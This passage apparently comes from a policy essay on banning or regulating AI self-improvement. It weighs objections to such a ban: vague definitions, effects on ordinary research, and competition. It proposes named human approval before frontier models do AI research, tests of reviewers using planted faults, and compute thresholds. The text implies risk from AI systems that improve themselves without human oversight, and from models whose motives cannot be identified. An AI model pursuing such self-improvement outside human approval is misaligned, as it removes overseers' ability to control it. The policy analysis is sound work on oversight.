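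Khanna's plan to require extensive insurance before release could go wrong for a similar reason. If insurers refused to cover the largest losses, the requirement would become a ban on release that Congress had never debated, and it still wouldn't affect a model used only inside the company. Stop orders and criminal penalties for individuals seem better suited to internal models, because they apply before the damage is done and to people who can still refuse to start the self-improvement.

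### Objections to a ban, and replies

The most common complaint is that nobody can define what the law would forbid. Companies use "RSI" for anything from coding assistants to full autonomy, and lawyers could argue for years over a phrase such as "meaningful human oversight". Bureau of AI makes the same complaint about emergency powers. California's recommendations and the SAFE outline both assume officials will recognise an emergency, but the summaries Bureau of AI examined don't explain what evidence would establish one.

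A narrower rule would avoid part of this problem. It might, for example, bar developers from putting a new frontier model to work on AI research until a named person with authority to refuse has approved it. An inspector could check who approved the model, when they did so, and whether it had started work before then. Reviewers could still approve models without studying them, so the regulator would also need to test reviewers with planted faults. The rule would also need to define a "new model", or a company could avoid asking for approval by making a long series of small updates. This would be difficult to draft, but lawmakers manage comparable problems in laws on insider trading and dangerous driving.

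A second objection is that a broad ban on systems that improve themselves could outlaw ordinary research. Many websites retrain their recommendation systems every night without a person approving the new version, and engineers have long used programs that search for better settings and adopt the best ones. The nonprofits' first court order would go beyond automated self-improvement and block a more capable model even if people had made every decision about it.

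Lawmakers can exempt most of this work by limiting the rule to very large models, as SB 53 does with its threshold of 10^26 calculations. AI could then run small experiments freely, but people would have to approve the results before they went into a frontier model. The threshold would need regular revision, because more efficient methods let developers build the same capability with less computing. It would also miss dangerous improvements that don't need a large training run, such as software that makes an existing model work much better. A regulator could address this by applying the rule to any major change to a system already above the threshold.

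Opponents also argue that a ban would help whoever ignores it. A California law might push research to Texas, and a federal law might give the lead to a foreign developer. The risk of research moving to another state is a reason to prefer a federal law, which would also reduce the pressure that American companies put on each other. The five developers in the nonprofits' lawsuit give competition as their reason for not stopping alone, and because all five are American, a federal law would cover much of that competition.

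The objection is stronger when it concerns foreign competitors, and no domestic law can fully answer it. Khanna's bill would direct the administration to seek enforceable agreements with other countries and to use export controls against dangerous projects abroad. Until such agreements exist, the effect of a national ban depends on how far ahead the country is and how much ground it would lose. A ban on the last step alone would let American developers keep using AI for most of the work, so they would lose less ground than under a general freeze. Congress could also require a review after a year, when it would know more about what foreign developers were doing and whether researchers had gotten better at identifying a model's motives.
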